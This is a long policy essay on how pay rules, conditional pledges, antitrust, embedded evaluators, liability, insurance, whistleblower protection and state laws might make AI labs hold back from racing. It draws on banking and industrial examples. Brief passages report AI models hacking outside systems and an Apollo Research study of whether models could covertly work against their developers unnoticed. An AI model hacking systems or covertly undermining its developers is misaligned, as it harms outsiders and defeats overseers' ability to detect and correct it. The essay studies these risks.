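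A bank's shareholders might want a banker to gamble because they keep the gains, while government deposit insurance and a possible bailout shift some of the losses to taxpayers. Rules on pay are weak when the people who write the contracts want the behaviour the rules are supposed to prevent. Owners of an AI lab who profit from speed would have the same reason to look for a way around such rules.

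### How long to hold the money back

Deferring bonuses allows time for problems to emerge before the bonuses are paid. It also costs money, because people want extra pay for waiting. Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, describes a study of six large British banks that found some evidence that deferral rules had raised total pay.

Britain loosened its rules on bankers' bonuses in October 2025. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority had made banks defer part of the most senior managers' bonuses for at least seven years. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut this to four years, which is now also the minimum for less senior risk-takers. The regulators had proposed five years for senior managers but chose four after hearing from the industry.

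They wanted simpler rules, and they wanted British banks to be able to compete for staff with banks in countries that have shorter deferral periods. They also hoped that banks would move some pay from salaries back into bonuses, which a bank can cancel. Their main evidence on safety was an internal analysis, which found that about 70 per cent of bad outcomes had emerged within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half within three.

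These figures make the new rules look stronger than they are, because banks can now start paying out deferred money a year after the award. Under the old rules, a bank had to defer £600,000 of a senior manager's £1 million bonus, and could pay the first instalment after three years and the last after seven. If it paid five equal instalments, it could still cancel £480,000 three and a half years after the award. Under the new rules, it must defer £468,000, which is 40 per cent of the first £660,000 and 60 per cent of the rest. If it pays a quarter of that each year, it can cancel only £117,000 after three and a half years. Yet more than a fifth of the bad outcomes in the PRA's analysis emerged during the fourth year.

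The PRA and FCA say that banks should freeze payments to anyone under investigation, and that they can cancel unpaid bonuses from other years (malus) and claw back money they have already paid. In the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, the regulators also strongly encouraged banks to make bonuses reflect failures of risk management as well as successes. Clawback is harder than malus because the bank has to recover money that the banker may have spent.

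### What deferral would do to an early release

Priya, an imaginary executive at an AI lab, has to decide whether to release a model now or wait for more tests. She will earn a bonus of £1 million if she releases it now and £850,000 if she waits. An early release has a 20 per cent chance of causing serious harm, while the extra tests would remove that risk. If the lab pays her bonus immediately, she earns £150,000 more by releasing the model now.

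Now suppose the lab withholds the whole bonus for five years and cancels it if the harm appears in that time. An early release is then worth £800,000 to her on average, so she waits. The table shows how easily this result can change.

| Five-year deferral, and... | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| the harm appears in year two | £800,000 | £850,000 |
| the harm appears in year eight | £1,000,000 | £850,000 |
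| the risk is a 1 per cent chance of destroying the company within five years | £990,000 | £850,000 |
| a rival's model has a 20 per cent chance of destroying both companies, whatever she does | £800,000 | £680,000 |
| the harm falls on outsiders, and the board cancels the bonus in only one case in four | £950,000 | £850,000 |

Deferring the bonus works in the first row because the harm arrives early, is fairly likely, and costs her the bonus only if she caused it. In the second row, she is paid before anyone notices the problem.

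The two rows about destroying a company show why deferral does little to discourage catastrophic risks. Priya can lose no more than her bonus, so she considers how likely the disaster is but not how large it would be. She would wait only if releasing the model gave her more than a 15 per cent chance of losing the money. When the danger comes from a rival, deferral reduces both figures by a fifth, so her choice stays the same, just as a shared catastrophe didn't change Omar's.

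The last row depends on the board. If the model harms people who have no claim on the lab, the lab's profits may not fall, and the directors may find it convenient to decide the cause is unclear. They would have a stronger reason to act if a court made the lab pay for the damage.

### Bank chiefs who had plenty to lose

Regulators also require banks to pay part of each bonus in shares, so that bankers lose money when the bank does. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 big American banks and found that in 2006 the average chief executive already held shares and options worth $87.5 million. The median was $35.6 million, and the median chief executive's holding was worth about eight times a year's pay. Richard Fuld of Lehman Brothers had $911.5 million at stake.

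These holdings did not protect the banks. A bank's shares tended to return 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008 if its chief executive's stake was one standard deviation larger. Banks that had given their chief executives larger cash bonuses or more options did no worse than the others after Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for other differences.

Share returns were reliably linked to the dollar value of a chief's stake but not to the percentage of the bank he owned. The dollar value is higher when the share price has soared, which may have happened at the banks that took the most risk, so the link doesn't show that large holdings caused the losses. But the results don't support the idea that more shares would have made these chiefs more careful.

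More than three quarters of the chiefs also reported selling no shares during the crisis. The chiefs lost an average of about $31.5 million on their shares, though the median loss was $5.1 million. Like the mortgage specialists who bought homes at the top of the market, they seem to have believed in what they were doing, and changing how people are paid can't make them act on doubts they don't have.

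Lucian Bebchuk and two colleagues at Harvard objected that an executive who has already cashed out a fortune can afford to lose the rest of his shares, so those losses don't prove that he had been careful. They calculated that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman had together taken about $2.4 billion out of their companies in bonuses and share sales from 2000 to 2008. Their argument supports deferring pay for longer, but it doesn't explain why so many chief executives kept shares they were free to sell.

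### Pay in the company's own debt

Shareholders' possible gains from a gamble have no limit, but lenders can get back only what they are owed. Some economists therefore want companies to pay executives partly in the company's own debt.

Suppose a company is worth £100 million and owes £60 million, which leaves £40 million for its shareholders. It could take a gamble that would leave it worth either £150 million or £20 million, with equal odds. The gamble would reduce the company's value to £85 million on average. But the shareholders' stake would rise to £45 million on average, because they would get £90 million if the gamble succeeded and nothing if it failed. The lenders would get £40 million on average, instead of £60 million. An executive who held the same percentage of the shares and the debt would turn the gamble down, because their combined holding would lose value on average.

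Bennett, Güntay and Unal compared 371 American bank holding companies and found that those whose chief executives held more of the company's debt relative to its shares in 2006 were less likely to default and did better in the financial crisis. Most of this debt was pensions that the bank had promised but might not be able to pay. The link may be partly because cautious people prefer that kind of pay, or because cautious boards offer it. Credit Suisse still got into serious trouble in 2023, even though from 2014 it had given senior staff awards that would become worthless if that happened.

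Paying an AI lab's leaders in company debt could backfire by making them less willing to slow down. They would fear bankruptcy from any cause, and slowing down might bankrupt a lab with enormous computing bills. This pay would protect the lab's lenders, but it would help people harmed by the lab's models only if the same accident also threatened the company.

### Bonuses for safety

A company can tie pay directly to safety. In April 2024 an American government review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers read officials' emails the year before. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in June that one third of the individual-performance portion of senior leaders' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

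The chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to cut his cash bonus that year because of the security failures, and the board roughly halved it, to $5.2 million. His total pay still rose from $48.5 million to $79.1 million, because most of it was in shares that had done well. The cut of about $5.5 million was less than 7 per cent of what he would otherwise have received.

Microsoft moved thousands of engineers to security work, but in July 2025 hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through flaws in its SharePoint software that an earlier update had not fully fixed. Attackers were meanwhile getting better, and nobody knows how many break-ins there would have been if Microsoft had kept its old bonuses.

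After a panel blew off one of its 737 MAX jets in flight in January 2024, Boeing made safety and quality determine 60 per cent of the annual bonus score at its commercial aircraft business. Financial results had previously determined 75 per cent, and safety and quality had been among the goals that made up the rest, so a small safety bonus had not prevented the accident. In October 2025 the American aviation regulator let Boeing raise production of the 737 MAX from 38 a month to 42, which suggests that quality had improved. But the new bonuses may have had little to do with this, because the regulator had also limited production and put more inspectors in the factories, and Boeing had a new chief executive.

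Safety bonuses can also reward the wrong thing. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the oil rig that exploded in 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. The company still paid its executives safety bonuses for 2010 and told shareholders that it had been its best year for safety. The bonus formula used how often accidents happened and how severe they could have been, so one catastrophe could not outweigh a year with few smaller accidents. After a public outcry, the executives gave the bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

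An AI lab that paid staff for a low number of incidents could make the same mistake, and would also give them a reason not to report incidents. It could instead reward people for finding serious flaws before a release and for finishing the planned tests, even when that delayed the launch. Such a bonus would reward caution that outsiders never see, which peer comparison hardly does. But someone other than the executives who want to launch would still need to decide which flaws were serious.

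## Do commitments, oversight and law make it easier to hold back?

A pay contract like Priya's changes what happens inside one company. If the second explanation is right, that isn't enough, because a cautious lab still loses ground to any rival that carries on. Promises between labs, outside inspectors and laws can affect rivals too. They can reduce what a lab loses by holding back, let it check that others are holding back, or make whoever causes harm pay for it.

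### Pledges that take effect only if others join

In the earlier example of two labs, each earned 25 if both released their systems and 40 if both waited, while a lab that waited alone lost 20. Suppose each lab can sign a pledge to wait that takes effect only if the other signs too. If the rival signs, signing raises a lab's earnings from 25 to 40. If the rival refuses, both labs release and the lab still earns 25. If competition is the only thing keeping a leader from waiting, she has no reason to refuse the pledge.

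Once both labs have signed, either can earn 70 by secretly breaking the pledge. Suppose a rival that finds out in time releases its own system, so that both earn 25. A lab still does better by cheating unless its rival has more than a two-in-three chance of finding out in time. Conditional pledges therefore depend heavily on inspection.

A pledge among more than two labs has to set how many must join. Requiring all of them lets a single holdout block the pledge, while requiring fewer lets the holdouts profit from the others' restraint. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect once at least 11 countries accounting for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it. It worked very well, but manufacturers were developing substitutes, and the treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, whereas an AI lab that stays out of a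 pledge faces no such penalty.

In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down if others verifiably did so, which comes closest to a pledge of this kind. Nobody has met that condition, so there is no evidence of whether Anthropic would slow down.

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a narrower trigger for pausing. A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and tell the other labs, which would then pause similar work. Labs may find this easier to agree on because none of them gives anything up until a danger appears.

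### What competition law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines four ways labs might break it: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up a market and sharing sensitive information. A joint pause looks most like restricting output, since competitors would be agreeing to supply less. The penalties can include prison, and customers who win in court can collect three times their losses.

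Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. Labs that agreed to slow down for safety reasons would be making much the same argument. A court would probably be more willing to accept shared testing standards, or a short pause after a failed test, because it could weigh the benefits against the harm to customers.

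Felstead argues that the possibility of a lawsuit, even one they would win, can deter labs from coordinating on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators what safety coordination they would permit. Later that year, the regulators withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

It is hard to tell how much the law has kept the labs from cooperating. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and several labs share safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But nobody has tried an agreed limit on capability. Felstead proposes new guidance and legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research. One such law from 1984 limits the damages companies can owe if they register a research project in advance.

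An antitrust exemption would let AI labs agree to release fewer models, but they could then also charge more for them. An outside body would therefore have to approve each agreement. The labs can avoid this problem by asking for a law instead, since American courts generally protect competitors who lobby the government together.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testers used to get access to a model shortly before its release, if at all. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the lab's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine from outside.

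Amodei committed Anthropic on 12 September to giving evaluators the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", among them outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Nobody can enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

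Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices.

Their first results came three weeks later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. The review also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research, a finding a company might be reluctant to publish about itself.

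METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry in a race, but a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic's restraint needs that evidence to know how fast Anthropic's research is going.

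A shared inspector might avoid the problem. METR now also works with OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other had kept an agreement, without passing on any secrets. Neither company has asked it to do this, and there is no agreement yet for it to check.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. On 16 November it signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

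In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the work but says it falls short of what Altman promised, because each assessor sees only what its own task requires. He also thinks Goodfire's role, mainly helping OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

Within hours of Amodei's promise, Altman said he would match it, and two months later he partly did. This is modest evidence for the Race to the Top, though OpenAI's accidents and the White House Accord were also pushing the company in that direction.

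The evaluators also need an income. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledges that no settled way exists to pay for independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators may see or report. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some interest in the industry's reputation. Anthropic and OpenAI also picked their own evaluators, unlike banks, which can't choose or dismiss their examiners.

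Embedded evaluators have so far produced public findings that would probably not have appeared otherwise, but there is no public evidence that they have stopped or delayed a model.

### A law or an agreement

On 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, as well as before its release.
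2. The government, or testers it licenses, must test frontier models and can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators must have employee-like access, much as bank supervisors do.
4. Companies must wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models above set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

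The power to stop training goes beyond Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for a power to block deployment. Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train and deserve more attention than they got. In September Amodei also considered capping the computing power that labs devote to capabilities, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a lab for making its models safer.

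How much a waiting period slows a lab depends on how much faster research would go with the new model than with the old one, which researchers can keep using while they wait. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would triple it. In a 75-day wait, the lab does work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it loses 25 days. If the new model would make research 20 times as fast, the lab loses more than 67 days. The rule would therefore slow labs most when AI was improving itself fastest, which is when Amodei wants them to slow down.

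Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, and in the first case it would lose less than five days of work. It is giving up more in other ways. Parekh reports that it delayed the start of training on its next model from November until at least January, moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei describes these steps as experiments and says no incident prompted the delay.

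The six-week delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will hold back while its rivals carry on. Amodei notes that six weeks is a lot when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Investors clearly didn't punish the company for announcing the delay, though they may have expected it to cost little or liked something else in the news.

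OpenAI proposed an agreement rather than a law. Its two principles, published the same day, are that labs should limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that they should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and people's own abilities improved, in a statement quoted in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore finds it comic that the head of one of the biggest labs worries that AI is moving too fast, as if he could do nothing about it.

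Parekh points out that OpenAI names no role for government, no waiting period and no means of enforcement. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, read OpenAI's principles as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His reading is too harsh if the labs later agree on numbers and an inspector. Without such an agreement, each lab in the two-lab example can still earn 70 by breaking its word.

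An American law could make it easier for American labs to hold back, but it would not bind Chinese labs. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that American rules would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. The size of this effect depends on how much Chinese progress comes from copying. If Chinese labs would soon catch up on their own, the size of the American lead limits how long American rules can delay more advanced AI.

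### Who would gain from the rules

David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture rests on the fixed costs of testing and auditing. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that sells $50 billion of AI and 10 per cent for one that sells $500 million. Sacks also says the rules make no sense for the thousands of small custom models that businesses build for themselves.

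Amodei's rules wouldn't apply to most of those businesses, since he limits them to the frontier. Sacks's objection is stronger for a start-up about to reach the frontier, which would take on all the costs of complying just as it began to threaten Anthropic. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anybody can download and alter. Exempting small models would ease Sacks's objection but leave that danger in place.

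Mandatory audits may favour Anthropic, but the waiting period applies to whoever has just built a significantly better model. Rivals could use the wait to catch up, so an incumbent that wanted only to protect its lead would have done better to leave the waiting period out.

Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even the best practice in Anthropic's Race to the Top woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in raising other labs to that standard while everyone races. But he agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

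Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. The Democrats will control both houses from January, but any bill also needs Trump's signature.

### Making labs pay for the harm

Liability changes the payoffs directly, because a lab that must compensate everyone it injures bears the cost of harm to outsiders. In the two-lab example, suppose the disaster also does 1,000 of damage to other people, and whoever released a system must pay for it. A lab that releases alone now expects to lose 30 instead of earning 70. If both release, each expects to lose 25, which is worse than the 20 it would lose by waiting. Each lab therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so the labs don't need an agreement.

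That result doesn't hold if the labs can't pay. If neither can pay more than 400, for example, a lab whose rival has released now loses 15 by releasing too and 20 by waiting, so it releases. Each lab will still wait if it trusts the other to wait, so the outcome again depends on trust.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons why liability may fail to make AI companies careful enough. One is that a company may be "judgment-proof", the lawyers' term for owing more than it has. Others include the race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout.

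Even a frontier lab worth more than a trillion dollars might be unable to compensate the victims of a disaster. Much of that value is profit that investors expect, and the disaster could wipe it out before the victims reached court. Victims would also have to prove that the lab had been careless and that its system had caused the harm. If the disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested making labs pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that they pay for the risk while somebody can still collect.

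### When an insurer can make a lab more careful

Compulsory insurance can get round the limit that a company's assets place on the damages it can pay. Suppose extra tests cost a lab $1 billion and cut the chance of a $500 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The tests are worth running because they prevent $2.5 billion of harm on average. The table shows what the lab itself saves by running them. The insurer in the last two rows charges a premium equal to the loss it expects.

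| The lab's position | What the tests save the lab | Does it run them? |
|---|---|---|
| It can pay for all the harm | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| It can pay no more than $100 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| It is fully insured, and the insurer checks for the tests | $2.5 billion off its premium | Yes |
| It is fully insured, and the insurer can't check | Nothing | No |

The last row shows moral hazard, in which a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them. Trout's argument depends on whether the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. An insurer can charge careful customers less, make customers bear part of each loss, inspect them, set conditions, or refuse to insure them. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules.

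Trout argues that these efforts matter most for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. Customers can stop buying a product that harms them, but a bystander whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack can't put that pressure on the lab.

Insurers competing for the labs' business might charge too little or skip awkward inspections. Trout therefore favours a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, with one specialised insurer covering the few big developers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its customers. Each lab would then lose money when another had an accident, so it would have reason to insist on inspections of its rivals. He would forbid a lab to meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would stay with the company.

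American nuclear operators already share some losses like this. After a costly enough accident at one plant, the operators of all the others must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The public carries the risk of losses above the total this raises, unless Congress finds the money elsewhere. AI insurance would need a similar limit, because no insurer could pay $500 billion. Insurers would also have to set prices with almost no past disasters to base them on.

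There is evidence that insurers have made some industries safer by enforcing safety codes and spreading good practice, and that they have failed in others, where customers complied only on paper or hid information. For frontier AI, there are arguments but no such evidence. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it didn't fund his research. He concedes that the market is unlikely to produce the insurer he wants unless the government steps in.

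### Making it cheaper to speak up

Inspectors and courts depend on insiders who are willing to talk. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Employees who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left, although he said the equity he risked losing made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Most people in his position would at least hesitate to refuse. If they signed and stayed silent, outsiders couldn't tell what they believed, which makes it harder to test whether doubts inside the labs are weak.

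Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take it back. OpenAI said it had never used this power. It dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises. Within weeks, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for the right to warn about risks. Several signed anonymously, so fear of losing equity was not the only thing keeping people quiet.

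California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some lab employees who report risks. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the authorities, or a manager who can act on the report, that the developer's work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. The protection covers reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, which matters because much of what worries lab staff is legal. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

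But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic, may well not be covered. It also doesn't require anyone to act on a warning. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

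These protections help most with the first explanation, because they make it less risky for an individual to dissent alone. They also help with the second, since a lab that secretly broke a pledge would have to rely on all its staff to keep quiet. The change at OpenAI in 2024 is evidence that removing a financial threat lets people speak. There is no good evidence yet on how many people have used SB 53.

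### What three states require

SB 53's main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

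| Requirement | Where it applies | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All three states | Judged against peers: outsiders can compare labs on caution |
| Report serious safety incidents | California within 15 days, New York within 72 hours | Weak doubts: leaders find it harder to ignore bad news |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | Judged against peers: dissent costs an individual less |
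| Annual independent audits, from 2028 | Illinois | Slowing down alone does not help: labs can better trust each other's claims |

None of these requirements makes a lab wait for its rivals or gives a state the power to stop a release, so the laws do little about the main problem in the second explanation. The fines are also small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. For the smallest company above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

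The frameworks that labs publish are also hard to credit to the laws. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and most such measures were voluntary. SB 53 does require companies to follow their frameworks, but the risk of being fined for breaking a promise gives them a reason to promise less. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. There is no sign that the law caused this, though it did not prevent it.

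An earlier, stronger California bill, SB 1047, would have applied the same rules to the labs and their main American rivals. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024. Musk supported it, and Anthropic said after the bill was amended that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

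OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government, and one national law would be better than fifty state laws. Still, a leader who would slow down if her rivals had to do the same should have found something to like in the bill. Models were much weaker then, and Altman may have become more worried since. A vote in Congress on rules like Amodei's would show whether the labs that now ask for limits will support a specific law that imposes them.
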